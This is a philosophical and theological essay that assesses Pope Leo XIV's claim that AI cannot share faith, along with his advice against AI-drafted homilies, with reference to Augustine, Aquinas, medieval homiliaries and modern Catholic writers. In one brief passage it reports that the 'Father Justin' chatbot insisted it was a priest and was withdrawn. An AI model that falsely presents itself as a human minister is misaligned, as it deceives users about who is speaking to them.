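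This argument will persuade people who already think of the mind as the Vatican does. Someone who defines thinking by what a system can do will reply that a computer fails to meet the departments' definition because they built the body and the soul into it. The departments drew on Aristotle, Aquinas and the Bible to support their view of human beings, but they spent less time on why a very different system could not have different kinds of experiences.

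The argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on knowing what goes on inside a machine. The Vatican described a moral agent as one who decides freely and accepts the consequences, and held that only humans, not machines, are such agents. A witness has to stand behind what he says, and early Christians used the Greek word for witness, *martys*, for people who died rather than take back their testimony. A chatbot's operator can have it defend the resurrection in one conversation and attack it in the next, and the chatbot faces no consequences for either. Future systems might hold their positions more steadily and have more at stake, so the argument is strongest against the tools that priests can use now.

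The emphasis on the body raises a difficulty within Catholic theology, because Aquinas held that angels, who have no bodies, had faith before they reached the full vision of God. If he was right, lacking a body cannot by itself rule out faith. The Vatican's claims about the body are more convincing as claims about *human* faith, which grows in creatures who fall ill, bury their parents and eat together. An angel with faith still could not speak as a fellow sufferer. On this view, AI differs from both angels and people because it has no intellect or will, in the catechism's sense, with which to assent to anything.

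### Present systems and the word "never"

Leo himself warned, in paragraph 98 of the encyclical, that statements about AI quickly become outdated. For example, in January 2025 the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* described typical AI systems as "narrow" and built for a specific function, such as translating a text or predicting a storm. In 2026 a priest can use a single model to translate a psalm, explain the Greek of the day's reading, draft the parish newsletter and plan a budget. If Leo's "never" was a forecast based on what AI could do in February 2026, it deserves no more confidence than other such forecasts.

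Others who discussed preaching by machines were more careful to distinguish current AI from future AI. Joshua Franklin, a rabbi in New York who had tried out a ChatGPT sermon, told his congregation that AI could not be empathetic, "not yet at least", as Crary reported. The Vatican's wording varies within a few paragraphs. The departments wrote that AI remains "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework", with inherent limitations, which implies that later systems will be confined too. Just after this, they wrote that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which allows that later systems might. Later they stated without qualification that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy.

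Leo probably intended the stronger kind of claim. *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026), a report from the United States bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes him as writing in his January message on communication that the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological". His "never" therefore seems to rest on a view of what human beings and manufactured things are, more than on what current products can do.

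Towards the end of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican quotes a passage from the Book of Wisdom, which Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reproduces. The biblical author mocks people who worship objects they have made, writing that the maker is better than his idols because he has life, "but they never have". The passage works well as the Vatican used it, as a warning against giving AI undue worth. It is weaker as proof that no artefact could ever have an inner life, since its author was attacking idolatry and had carved figures in mind.

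David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, has made a serious case that a machine could have experiences. He imagined replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on behaving as before. If experience depended on living cells, it would have to disappear either all at once, when a single cell was swapped, or gradually, while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both outcomes hard to believe and concluded that a silicon system with the right organisation would have experiences too. The thought experiment challenges the view that being made of silicon rules out experience, but it doesn't show that language models feel anything, because they aren't copies of brains.

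In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems for them. None of the systems they examined was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they found no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the features. Asking a chatbot about its inner life would not help much, because it learned to talk about experience from people who have it. Its statement that it loves Christ, or that it does not, would therefore be weak evidence either way.

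One Catholic reply to this case is that the right organisation is not enough to produce a mind that can believe. The Vatican attributes to the soul both free will and the mind's ability to reach beyond the material world, and Catholic teaching holds that God creates each human soul directly. On this view, an engineer who reproduced every function of the brain would still not have made such a mind.

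Defenders of the argument can also grant that machines might have experiences and argue that faith needs more. Dogs have experiences, but Catholics don't think that dogs believe in God. Faith takes an intellect and a will that grace has moved. Aquinas thought that what people know by faith surpasses even an angel's natural knowledge, so an angel that God left with only its natural powers might have had no faith. If an angel's intelligence does not reach that far by itself, a larger model's will not either, so AI gets no closer to faith as it improves.

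This second reply supports "never" less well than it seems to. Neither humans nor machines can produce faith by their own power, so the need for grace does not distinguish them. A defender of "never" has to add that God gives faith to people and will not give it to machines. Turing raised this difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to the objection that God has given souls to humans but not to machines. He suggested that the objection limits God's power, and that building thinking machines would usurp God's role no more than having children does. He admitted that theological arguments did not much impress him, but his reply is fair on the objection's own theological terms.

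A Catholic could answer that nothing in scripture or Church teaching suggests that God means to give faith to a computer, and that the promises of the Gospel are addressed to human beings. That is a good reason for a Catholic to expect that it will not happen, but it does not show that it is impossible. Leo's "never" therefore depends on the Catholic doctrine of the soul and is about as secure as that doctrine. For someone who thinks that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, Leo's claim is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

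Leo's advice to the priests requires only that no AI tool available to them in February 2026 had known and loved Christ. This is much weaker than the claim that AI can never share faith, and many people who reject the Catholic view of the soul would accept the weaker claim.

### Russell Moore's argument

Russell Moore, an American evangelical who edited the magazine Christianity Today, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *AI Might Teach, But It Can't Preach* (2023), he accepted that a chatbot could write orthodox, biblically sound and well-argued sermons every week, adapted to a denomination and its preferred Bible translation. He thought that none of this would make it a preacher. He wrote that people who listen to preaching hear "not just a word about God but a word from God".

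He took the idea from Saint Paul's second letter to the Corinthians, where Paul describes himself and his companions as ambassadors for Christ, through whom God makes his appeal. Moore compared a congregation to the parents of a missing soldier who are waiting for an officer to come to the door and tell them whether their son is alive or dead. The wording matters somewhat, but Moore thought such news should come from a human being, in person, and never by text or email.

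Moore's argument depends on who sent the messenger and on the messenger being there in person, while Leo's depends on what the messenger has lived through. An ambassador can deliver a message faithfully while privately disagreeing with his government, and an officer who comes to the door with news of a soldier's death need never have met the soldier. Moore comes close to Leo when he writes that a sermon at its best comes from "a fellow redeemed sinner" who has wrestled with the text, but his argument would work without this point. Glenn's blog post, with its evidence of a changed life, is a better Protestant parallel to Leo's claim.

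| | Leo XIV | Moore |
|---|---|---|
| What preaching is | Sharing the faith | A word from God |
| What the preacher needs | Experience of knowing and loving Christ | A commission, and presence in person |
| What AI can do | Not discussed in the remark | Research, write, perhaps orate |
| Effect of a machine that had experiences | The argument would need a further premise about grace | Little, if God sends only people |

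Moore's version has the advantage of not depending on whether a machine could be conscious, since a conscious machine that nobody had sent would still be no ambassador. It also fits Romans 10, where the preacher must be sent, better than Leo's does. Its weakness is that Moore assumes God sends only human beings, and he later seemed less sure of his position. In May 2024 he asked whether God could raise up children for Abraham from chatbots, echoing John the Baptist's warning that God could do so from stones, but he left the question open.

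Moore's insistence that the messenger be there in person also fits awkwardly with his own proof text. Paul appealed to the Corinthians in a letter, which someone else presumably read aloud to them.

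## Older cases of borrowed sermons and unbelieving preachers

Whoever read Paul's letter aloud in Corinth was delivering another man's words, and Christian preachers have often done the same since, some because they could not compose a sermon. Others have preached a morality they did not practise or doctrines they did not believe. Leo XIV said that a true homily must share the preacher's own faith, and these preachers are difficult cases for that definition. The Church had to decide what their preaching was worth many centuries before AI could draft sermons.

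### Bad lives and bad motives

In *On Christian Doctrine*, a handbook on interpreting and teaching scripture that he finished in about 426, Augustine wrote that a speaker's life does more than his style to win people's obedience. He added that a man who speaks wisely but lives wickedly can still teach people who are eager to learn. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells the crowd to do what the scribes and Pharisees say and not what they do, because they sit "in Moses' seat". Augustine inferred that the office keeps the teaching sound, because a bad preacher whose position rests on the Church's doctrine does not dare to teach his own.

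Augustine thought that preachers who did not live as they preached still did good to many people, but would do good to many more if they did. He wrote that some listeners look for an excuse and ask the preacher why he does not do what he tells them to do. They come to despise him, and then the word he preaches.

Augustine also relied on Paul's letter to the Philippians. Writing from prison, Paul reported (1:15–18) that some people were preaching Christ out of goodwill and others out of envy, hoping to make his imprisonment harder. Paul was glad that Christ was being proclaimed, whether "in pretence or in truth". Augustine commented that a man with a deceitful mind can preach the truth, though he does not preach it truthfully.

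Paul was glad about his rivals' preaching only because its content was right, and he did not praise the rivals themselves. In his letter to the Galatians, he cursed anyone who preached a different gospel. The rivals' motives were bad, but they probably believed what they said. The passage shows that a preacher with insincere motives can spread the content of the faith, but it is weaker evidence about a preacher who has no faith.

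Jean Meslier is a clearer case of an unbelieving preacher. He was the priest of the French village of Étrépigny for forty years, and after his death in 1729 people found a long manuscript in which he told his parishioners that he thought all religion was false. On a strict reading of Leo's definition, Meslier never gave them a true homily after he stopped believing. But as long as he kept his opinions out of his sermons, they heard Catholic teaching from him, and some may have believed because of it.

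### Sermons by somebody else

Before turning to borrowed sermons, Augustine advised that a man who cannot be both wise and eloquent should speak wisely without eloquence, and that if he cannot manage even that, his way of living can be his sermon. Chapter 29, which the Christian Classics Ethereal Library publishes online as *It is Permissible for a Preacher to Deliver to the People*, then deals with men who can deliver a sermon well but cannot compose one. Nobody can blame them for memorising and preaching what a wiser and more eloquent person has written, "supposing them to do it without deception". Augustine did not say whether they had to name the writer. He even saw an advantage in the practice, since many preachers who deliver one good teacher's text will not contradict one another.

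One objection to borrowing sermons was that God, through the prophet Jeremiah, condemns those who steal his words from their neighbours. Augustine answered that a thief takes what belongs to someone else, whereas the word of God belongs to everyone who obeys it. He thought the real thief was the man who speaks well but lives badly, because his words seem to come from his own mind but have nothing to do with how he lives.

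On this account, a preacher comes to own a sermon by obeying it, whoever wrote it. Augustine said that a wicked man who writes well might write a sermon for a good man who does not. The writer then produces something that isn't his, while the speaker "receives from another what really belongs to himself". Preachers who could not have written a sermon themselves "make it their own by composing their lives in harmony with it".

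Augustine's case of a preacher delivering a sermon by a wicked author is the closest older case to the AI-drafted homily. In both, the text comes from a source without a life to support it, and the preacher supplies that life. The comparison is not exact, because Augustine's author is human and may well believe what he writes. Augustine was worried about hypocrites, who "profess that they know God" and deny him by what they do, and he had no reason to consider a text whose author could not have believed anything.

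Augustine also told anyone who dictates a sermon for others to ask God first for the right words, as Queen Esther did before she spoke to the king. The preacher should pray for the writer while the sermon is being written. Once he has the text, he should pray for his own delivery and for his listeners, and if it goes well he should thank God. A priest with an AI draft can do most of this, but nobody prayed while the text was being composed, and he has no author to pray for, except perhaps the AI's engineers. Augustine's preacher also had to learn the sermon by heart, repeating the words to himself many times before he delivered it, which a priest reading from a printout doesn't have to do.

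### Paul the Deacon's collection

In the Middle Ages borrowing became an organised practice. Compilers put together homiliaries, books of sermons arranged by the Sundays and feasts of the year. Most of the sermons came from the Church Fathers, the influential Christian writers of the first centuries. The Protestant historian Philip Schaff wrote in *The Sermon* (CCEL), a chapter of his nineteenth-century history of the Church, that most priests were too ignorant to prepare their own sermons and that the best they could do was read out the Fathers, as Augustine had advised.

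Schaff also wrote that, in response, a synod of bishops at Aix in 802 told priests to learn the creeds and the Lord's Prayer and to understand the Sunday homilies "as models of preaching". Synods at Tours in 813 and Mainz in 847 required every bishop to own a collection of homilies and translate it into the Romance or German that people spoke. A sermon by the sixth-century pope Gregory the Great would thus have reached a Frankish village somewhat adapted to its listeners, even if the local priest had contributed nothing.

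Charlemagne, the king of the Franks, commissioned the most famous collection from Paul the Deacon, a monk of Monte Cassino in southern Italy. Guiliano (2021), in *The Homiliary of Paul the Deacon*, reconstructed its contents from the early manuscripts and dated it to the late 790s. According to a review of Guiliano's book by Mesquita (2023), the collection has 247 entries, 114 for the winter half of the year and 133 for the summer, and nearly all are readings from the Fathers. Paul chose, ordered and edited the texts. He drew most heavily on the English monk Bede, Pope Leo I, Gregory and an Italian bishop whom scholars call Maximus II. Some of his attributions were wrong, so a priest who read from the collection could be mistaken about whose words he was using.

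Historians have disagreed about whether Charlemagne meant Paul the Deacon's homiliary for preachers. Some Protestant writers held that he ordered it so that lazy and ignorant clergy would at least have something to recite to the people. The Catholic Encyclopedia's 1910 article *Homiliarium* rejected this as a misrepresentation and argued from the king's own decree that Paul compiled the book for the breviary, although preachers later used it too. A late ninth-century copy now in Karlsruhe, which the library lists as *Homiliarium Pauli Diaconi*, opens with a verse in which Paul offers the king "verba legenda", words to be read. The phrase doesn't show which use Paul intended, since a monk could read the words in choir and a priest could read them from a pulpit.

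The argument about Charlemagne's purpose matters less in light of Guiliano's study. He found evidence that people used the homiliary for preaching, liturgical reading and private study, and that communities shortened it, enlarged it and took extracts from it to suit themselves. Mesquita reports that Guiliano listed 408 surviving copies, from the ninth century to the sixteenth. According to the encyclopedia, other compilers did produce collections specifically for preaching. Aelfric, an English monk, translated passages from Augustine, Bede, Gregory and others into plain Anglo-Saxon and worked them into continuous sermons. After the Reformation, the Church of England issued two Books of Homilies for clergy who could not be trusted to write their own.

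For centuries, Catholic bishops accepted borrowed preaching and often organised it, which is fairly good evidence that they did not think a preacher had to compose his own homilies. It is weaker evidence that they thought borrowing was good, because their priests barely understood Latin and, as The Conversation notes, a priest's chief responsibility at the time was to say Mass. Priests today have usually had years of seminary training, so they could less easily use the same excuse.

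### The Donatists and the unworthy minister

Christians had already fought over unworthy ministers, though the quarrel was about sacraments. In 303 the Roman government began persecuting Christians and ordered clergy to hand over their scriptures for burning. Some obeyed. After the persecution ended, many Christians in North Africa refused to recognise these clergy or anyone they had ordained. This group, called the Donatists after their bishop Donatus, believed that traitors could not give a valid sacrament, and they rebaptised Catholics who joined them. They could appeal to Cyprian, a martyred bishop of Carthage who had held in the previous century that baptism by heretics was void.

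Petilian, a Donatist bishop, argued that anyone who knowingly receives faith from a faithless man receives guilt instead. Augustine replied that a person receives faith from Christ, whoever performs the baptism. His side won, and the resulting rule is still Catholic teaching.

Petilian's principle looks a lot like the assumption in Leo's argument that a witness can share only what he has. Aquinas considered a version of it in the *Summa Theologiae* (III, question 64, article 5; English text at New Advent). The objection is that wicked ministers cannot give grace because they have none, and "no one gives what he has not". Aquinas answered that ministers do not give grace by their own power. Christ gives it through them as his instruments, just as water flows through a pipe whether the pipe is silver or lead. Aquinas also compared good ministers to a workman's hand, which is a living instrument,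 and wicked ones to his axe, which is a lifeless one. Christ works through both, and the sacrament is genuine either way.

In article 9 he applied the same reasoning to belief and concluded that "even an unbeliever can confer a true sacrament". The unbeliever must still intend to do what the Church does, but he can intend this even if he thinks the rite achieves nothing. The Church's faith makes up for what his own lacks. An actor who performs a baptism in a play has no such intention, so he does not baptise anyone even if he uses water and the right words, as Catholic Answers' *ex opere operato* explains.

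The Latin phrase in that title means that a sacrament works by the performance of the rite. The Vatican teaches in paragraph 1128 of its catechism that Christ's power acts in a sacrament "independently of the personal holiness of the minister", although the good the sacrament does also depends on the recipient's disposition. Even so, Aquinas thought that a priest in a state of serious sin committed a further sin by giving the sacraments.

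### Why preaching differs from a sacrament

Catholic teaching does not extend the same rule to preaching. If it did, an unbelieving priest could give as true a homily as a saint, and Leo's definition would be wrong. According to paragraph 1550 in the Catechism of the Catholic Church's *The Sacrament of Holy Orders in the Economy of Salvation*, the Holy Spirit ensures that a minister's sin cannot stop the sacraments from bearing fruit, but in many of his other acts he leaves "human traces" that can do harm. A homily belongs with these other acts, since preaching is not one of the seven sacraments.

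One reason for the difference is who chooses the words. The rite supplies them at a baptism, and Aquinas held that they express the Church's intention whatever the priest is thinking. In a homily the preacher usually decides what to say, so his mistakes and evasions become part of it. So a medieval priest who read Gregory aloud from an approved book was safer than a priest who writes his own sermons, because he had less chance to add his own ideas.

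Preaching also works differently because listeners have to understand a homily, and how they receive it depends partly on whether they trust the preacher. The listeners Augustine describes, who despised the preacher and then the word, stopped listening because of the preacher, not because they disagreed with the doctrine.

Aquinas's main worry about sacraments applies less strongly to homilies. In a passage from his *Summa contra Gentiles* that *Summary Against Modern Thought* reproduces, he argued that if a minister's malice could block a sacrament, nobody could be confident of salvation, and people would be placing their hope in a mere man. A parishioner who hears an insincere homily can still receive Communion at the same Mass and hear a better preacher the following week.

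Some of his worry remains, though. The Vatican also teaches, in paragraph 1122, that the word of God and the faith by which people assent to it prepare them for the sacraments. If nobody could come to faith through an unbelieving preacher, Meslier's villagers would still have depended on a mere man, only at an earlier stage. A Catholic who accepts Aquinas's reasoning should therefore want to say that the content of the faith can reach people through a preacher who has none, and that God can use it, though such a preacher cannot give them his own witness.

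Aquinas thought a priest's devotion could matter even in the sacraments. A better priest does not make a better baptism, he wrote, but God may hear the priest's prayers and give the person being baptized something more. If so, a priest who prays for his people before he preaches may help them too, no matter who wrote the sermon.

### Lackey's teacher

Philosophers have had a similar argument about how people gain ordinary knowledge through testimony, which means learning something by being told it. On the usual view, according to Philosophy Now's review of Jennifer Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, words only express a speaker's beliefs, and the listener learns from those beliefs. Lackey, an American philosopher, argues that the listener learns from the words.

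Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a devout Christian and creationist who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. Stella knows that her creationism rests on faith and that the scientific evidence is against it. She thinks a teacher has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she prepares careful lessons from good sources and tells the class that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. The children believe her. Lackey says they now know it, although their teacher neither knows nor believes it.

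In *Learning from Words*, another review of the book, Zimmerman (2008) thought she had made her case, provided that the testimony is reliable as well as "safe and sensitive". Roughly, statements made in this way must usually be true, this one must not have been true by luck, and the speaker would not have made it if it were false. Stella's lessons meet these conditions because of how she prepares them. Augustine's bad preachers meet them fairly well for a similar reason, because their office restrains them from inventing doctrine. An AI-written summary of the creed could also do well if a competent priest checks it.

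Some philosophers have replied that the case does not refute the usual view, because the biologists whose work Stella read do believe in evolution. A common defence of borrowed sermons relies on the same idea. Gregory the Great believed what he wrote, so a homily of his in Paul the Deacon's book came from a believer even if the priest reading it was barely paying attention. An AI draft has no such author, although many believers wrote texts that the model learned from.

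Defenders of the usual view can also say that a person who passes on words without taking a view of them is no more a witness than an answering machine. Stella is in a better position because she understands the lesson and takes responsibility for its accuracy. A priest who prints out a homily on Saturday night and reads it on Sunday without preparation may not do even that much.

Stella's pupils need a fact from her, and she can teach it whatever she believes. They don't need to see what it is like to live by the theory of evolution. If one asks whether she believes the lesson, she can say no and point to the fossils. A priest who said he didn't believe in the resurrection would have no such evidence to point to, and most of his parish would reasonably feel that he had taken something back. Lackey's example therefore supports the view that an unbeliever can pass on content, but it doesn't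 show that an unbeliever can share faith as an act.

### From the claim to the advice

Suppose Leo is right that AI can never share faith, and suppose a priest has firm faith but writes badly, perhaps because he preaches in his third language. On Monday he reads the Sunday Gospel and prays about it, and on Wednesday he asks a language model for a draft. He prays over the draft for three days, cutting a touching but invented story about his grandmother and a paragraph on patience that he can't yet say honestly. On Sunday he tells the parish how he prepared, then sincerely preaches what remains.

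Leo's claim does not show that this priest has failed to share his faith, because it is about what the machine lacks, and the priest does not lack it. He believes what he says and takes responsibility for it, and if he also lives by it, the words are his by Augustine's standard. AI's inability to share faith is a good reason not to have a chatbot preach, but it is not by itself a reason to stop a believing priest from using a chatbot's draft.

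Leo's advice follows from his claim only with a further premise about how a priest's faith gets into a homily. The simplest would be that a preacher shares his faith only through words he has composed himself, out of his own encounter with the reading. The advice then follows, but it also follows that Augustine's memorising preachers did not share their faith, and neither did the priests who read from Paul the Deacon. A Catholic could accept that and say that the Church tolerated borrowed sermons as makeshifts when it had nothing better. But Augustine did not describe them as makeshifts. He said that when one true believer writes for another, "both parties speak what is their own".

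A narrower premise would require the words to begin in some believer's faith, though not necessarily the preacher's. This is attractive because it allows nearly all the older cases and still excludes AI. But it is difficult to say what the believing author contributes once a believing preacher has taken over the text. If the author contributes insight, such as Gregory's sense of what a grieving person can bear to hear, that insight is in the words, and a good enough AI draft might have it too. If the contribution does not show in the words, it is hard to see how the parish would notice its absence. Augustine's wicked author is also a problem for this premise, since he contributes only skill with words. He may believe in some sense, but Augustine gave his belief no part in making the sermon the good man's own.

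Leo could instead rely on a practical premise, that priests who can get a finished text will mostly stop praying over the readings. This is plausible, and it fits the context of his aside, which came after he talked about muscles and before he talked about prayer. It would also count against websites of ready-made homilies. But it is a prediction about busy people, so it can be true of most priests and false of the one in the example. It supports his words as advice to a roomful of clergy, but it does not show that an AI-drafted homily is a false one.

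Leo's remark that people want to see the priest's faith also seems to rest on a premise about honesty. If a model writes a moving passage about doubt and parishioners take it for the priest's own experience, they believe something false about him. Augustine's condition about deception covers this case, and a priest can meet it by saying where the text came from and never claiming experiences he has not had.

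Augustine taught that a preacher can make another's words his own by praying over them and living by them. The priest in the example prayed all week and meets this standard. Leo would have to reject Augustine's teaching to find fault with him.

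## How Catholic writers connect preaching to sacraments and the body

Augustine's standard concerns only a priest's words, prayers and way of life, so he could meet it while alone in his study. Several Catholics who agree with Leo XIV have instead based their arguments on the body. Catholics believe that God gives grace in the sacraments through visible signs such as water and oil, and that one person normally gives the sacraments to another face to face. If preaching works similarly, a machine may be unable to preach for the same reason it cannot forgive sins.

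Leo did not make this comparison when he warned the priests of Rome about homilies, but later in the same conversation he talked about screens, visiting the sick and the importance of a priest being there in person.

### Visiting the sick

Romano De Angelis, who asked the third question, told Leo XIV that he had once fallen ill in the afternoon and learned the next morning that his fellow priests had checked on him in hourly shifts all night. Leo replied by urging priests to meet regularly, "and not via a screen". He acknowledged that meeting on a screen has some value, but he wanted priests to share their joys and difficulties in person. He described a group of Chicago priests who had agreed on their ordination day to meet once a month. When he got to know them, one was 93, and the survivors still met to pray and discuss an article they had all read beforehand.

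In answer to the fourth question, about old age, Leo recalled that a parish priest used to set aside a day, perhaps every Thursday, to take Communion and the oil of the sick to everyone who was ill. Now that there are fewer priests and more old people, many parishes send lay people with Communion. Leo called this "a beautiful service" but said it did not mean the priest could stay at home looking at the internet while others did the visiting.

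Only a priest can anoint the sick, but a lay person can bring them Communion, and they receive the same sacrament. Leo wanted the priest to go even when the rules did not require it, because he regarded closeness to suffering people as part of a priest's work. He likewise wanted priests to write their own homilies, though someone or something else could supply the text without breaking any rule. Unlike an AI, however, the lay visitor is a person who can sit by the bed and hold a hand, and Leo had only praise for her.

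He thought priests could do some ministry without being physically present. He told the priests to call the sick as well as visit them, and said that a priest confined to bed can still serve people and communities by praying for them.

Leo returned to the subject in September, when he told a general audience that AI risks making relationships more virtual and less personal (Peterson, 2026, *Pope Leo warns technology cannot replace the value of human relationships*). A columnist in the National Catholic Reporter listed disregard for the body among the main concerns of Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, though the columnist admitted to being especially alert to that theme. In the encyclical's conclusion, Leo discusses the Eucharist and the Incarnation, the belief that God became a human being in Jesus. Both involve Christ's body, so neither is just a matter of sending information. These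 beliefs explain why Catholics care about the body, but they are a weaker guide to who should draft a homily, since even Jesus's words reach most Catholics through a printed book.

### Morin's chatbot confessor

Father Jim Morin, who teaches at a seminary in Nebraska, makes the most detailed argument about homilies that starts from a sacrament. It appears in *A Disembodied Gospel*, an essay for the Catholic magazine The Lamp. Morin refuses to use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and he must have written the essay after Grok appeared in late 2023. He does not mention Leo or the February audience, so his argument parallels Leo's rather than replying to it.

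Morin imagines a chatbot that hears confessions. The penitent confesses aloud, and the machine answers, always in a male voice, with encouragement, advice and the words of absolution, which a priest says to forgive sins in God's name. It is always patient and adjusts its advice to the penitent's age, language and state of life. It follows the best Catholic moral theology and takes the relevant canon law into account. The Vatican's doctrine office has approved it, and the local bishop decides when and where to offer it.

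Morin makes the chatbot so good that most of the practical reasons for rejecting it no longer apply. Confessing to someone else makes people examine themselves, and hearing words of mercy helps them feel forgiven, but a chatbot might have the same effects. Priests are trained to judge repentance and resolve moral doubts, and in effect the chatbot is too. Confession also reconciles the penitent with the Church, which is harder for software because it isn't a member. Morin thinks any Catholic who has learned the faith knows that the chatbot could not replace a priest's absolution, and he wants to know why it couldn't.

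His answer starts from the purpose of Christian life. The creed promises the resurrection of the body, so he regards a bodiless existence in heaven as temporary and less than human. He also objects to treating the Church as a source of correct information or a "vending machine" for grace, because the Church teaches and gives grace as a body whose members are bound together by love. A parent who teaches a child the faith imperfectly but with love therefore gives more than a very knowledgeable AI, as does a loving priest who rambles in the confessional and absolves quickly.

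For Morin, this love comes from Christ's death on the cross, where Jesus offered his body and blood. He asks what it could mean "to lay down a life, if there is no living body to offer". Catholics take part in Christ's sacrifice through words "pronounced with human breath" and through sacraments that use water, oil, bread and wine. In each of these, the minister and the recipient can show each other Christ's love in the flesh. A chatbot cannot do this, and Morin suggests this may be the deepest reason the sacraments require people to meet.

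Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Church teaching, created a chatbot called Father Justin, a much worse version of Morin's imaginary confessor. According to another essay in The Lamp, one user reported that it had approved of baptising someone with Gatorade, a sports drink, although baptism requires water. Catholic Answers eventually "laicized" the chatbot, the term for removing a man from the clergy. The essayist attributed this to the bot's insistence that it was a priest, not to its failure to answer certain questions. Morin's confessor would be open to the same objection even if it never made a mistake.

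### From confession to homilies and bulletins

Morin expects most Catholics to agree with him up to this point, since nobody is seriously proposing AI confessors. He then applies the same reasoning to homilies. He admits that AI could help with them by drawing on far more texts than an average priest remembers, improving their structure, finding a suitable story and perhaps keeping them short. He even imagines an officially approved AI that has learned from the best preachers.

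Morin argues that the Church would lose love if priests used AI for their homilies. A homily can be an act of love from a shepherd to his sheep, he says, but one that AI has generated or assisted becomes "an act of propaganda", because the priest is no longer giving himself to his people and "is delivering something he does not possess". Morin prefers even a bad homily to one made with AI. If the priest is caring and prayerful but has no talent, his love can still come through, and if he is lazy, his congregation has an opportunity to forgive him.

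This is generous to lazy priests, and it is hard to see why the same generosity shouldn't extend to a priest who reads out a chatbot's homily because he couldn't be bothered to write one. His congregation can forgive him too. And not every priest who uses AI is lazy. A priest who looks after four parishes and has just conducted a child's funeral may ask for a draft out of love, because he wants his people to hear something better than he could write that night.

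Father Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, is much less patient with preachers who don't prepare. In America Magazine's podcast episode *Should priests use A.I. for homily help?* (2026), he told them that ChatGPT or Claude would do "a better job than you". McGuire is a former technology executive, and Mares (2026) reported in *Meet the Silicon Valley priest advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics* that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had invited him to advise on its ethical framework. He is close to the industry, but his claim is easy to believe if "better" means clearer and better organised. Morin could accept it, because he values the unprepared priest's homily for what passes between the priest and his people rather than for its quality.

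Morin ends with his most radical claim, arguing that the same logic should keep AI out of everything the Church does, including the parish bulletin, the weekly sheet of Mass times and notices. He grants that using AI for a bulletin may do no obvious harm, but he fears that a parish that pursues efficiency will gradually forget that it is a community of love.

A chatbot confessor fails immediately, whatever parishioners think of it, but the harm from an AI-written bulletin depends on a gradual change in attitudes, which Morin predicts without giving evidence. It is also unclear why AI should have this effect if photocopiers, email lists and accounting software do not. He might reply that they do, since he thinks people's understanding of the parish has already eroded, but then his complaint is about efficiency in general, not AI.

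### What absolution requires

Under the Church's rules, only a priest can absolve. He needs the Church's authorisation to hear confessions, and he must intend to do what the Church does. The chatbot fails because it isn't a priest, whether or not it is kind. This is a simpler explanation than Morin's, which is that the chatbot lacks love and a body.

A sacrament does not depend on the minister's holiness, so a bored confessor who dislikes the penitent still absolves him. A lack of love therefore cannot be what invalidates a chatbot's absolution. The lack of a body matters more, because priest and penitent must normally be in each other's presence rather than on the telephone.

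The person who baptises needs the right intention but not faith. In an emergency anyone can baptise, even an atheist nurse, if they use water and the right words and intend what the Church intends. A hospital robot could pour the water and play a recording of the words, but it would not intend anything.

| Act | Who must do it | What a machine lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Absolving a penitent | A priest | Ordination and intention |
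| Anointing the sick | A priest | Ordination and intention |
| Baptising in an emergency | Anyone with the right intention | Intention |
| Giving the homily at Mass | A bishop, priest or deacon | Ordination |
| Drafting the homily | No rule | Nothing that a rule requires |

Morin's comparison does not fit a homily that AI drafts and a priest delivers, because an ordained man still stands in front of his people and speaks with human breath. The equivalent in confession would be a priest who asks a chatbot how to advise people with gambling debts before hearing their confessions himself. Morin might well disapprove of him, but nobody would doubt that he had absolved them.

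Morin's point about love is more convincing as an explanation of why Christ would have wanted human ministers. Read that way, it gives priests a reason to write their own homilies, just as it gives them a reason to be patient in the confessional. But an impatient priest has still heard a confession, and by the same reasoning a priest who preaches from an AI draft has still given a homily.

### Instruments and agents

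An essayist who answered Leo directly in the National Catholic Reporter compared AI with the objects used in worship, not with the priest. The essayist saw no conflict between technology and the liturgy, which uses woven vestments, printed books, chalices, microphones, lighting and screens. Even the bread and wine depend on farmers' knowledge of crops and winemakers' knowledge of fermentation. But the essayist called all of these "instruments, not agents", writing that "Bread does not consecrate itself" and that a chalice decides nothing. In this view, grace comes from God and passes through objects that a person uses.

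The essayist argues that AI does not intend truth or take responsibility for what it produces, so the danger starts when people treat this instrument as a subject. This supports Leo less than it seems to, because a priest may presumably use an instrument, as he does a microphone. The essayist has to explain what makes AI different.

The most likely explanation is that a microphone does not choose the words, while a language model does part of the work that an agent normally does, though nobody can hold it responsible for the result. The essayist came close to this point in objecting to "outsourced" discernment. That objection is a good one when a priest reads out whatever the chatbot gives him, but it is much weaker when he goes through a draft line by line and decides what his people need to hear, because he is still doing the discernment himself.

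The essayist also drew on Bishop Erik Varden of Trondheim, who began preaching the Vatican's Lenten retreat three days after Leo's remark. Varden compared priests to angels, who in Christian tradition are personal minds that stand before God and guide people. He said an encounter with an angel is always personal and "cannot be replaced by a download or a chatbot".

This comparison fits badly with Morin's emphasis on flesh and breath, because angels have no bodies. Varden took it partly from John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century English theologian, but Newman also argued, in "Men, not Angels, the Priests of the Gospel", a sermon he published in 1849, that God sent weak men to preach because they could sympathise with sinners as angels could not. Varden's comparison requires only that the preacher be a person, while in Newman's sermon it matters that he is human and weak. Both rule out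 a chatbot as a preacher, at least if a chatbot is not a person, but neither settles whether a human preacher may use one.

### Cameli's three marks of proclamation

Louis Cameli (2026), a Chicago priest, agreed with Leo in *Priests*, an essay for America magazine, that AI cannot share faith, but thought the Pope's assessment "needs more development". A friend had told him about a Mass in another city where the priest read out a well-organised and apparently accurate homily that the friend felt was AI-generated. Cameli didn't know what had given his friend this impression, and he didn't report whether it was right.

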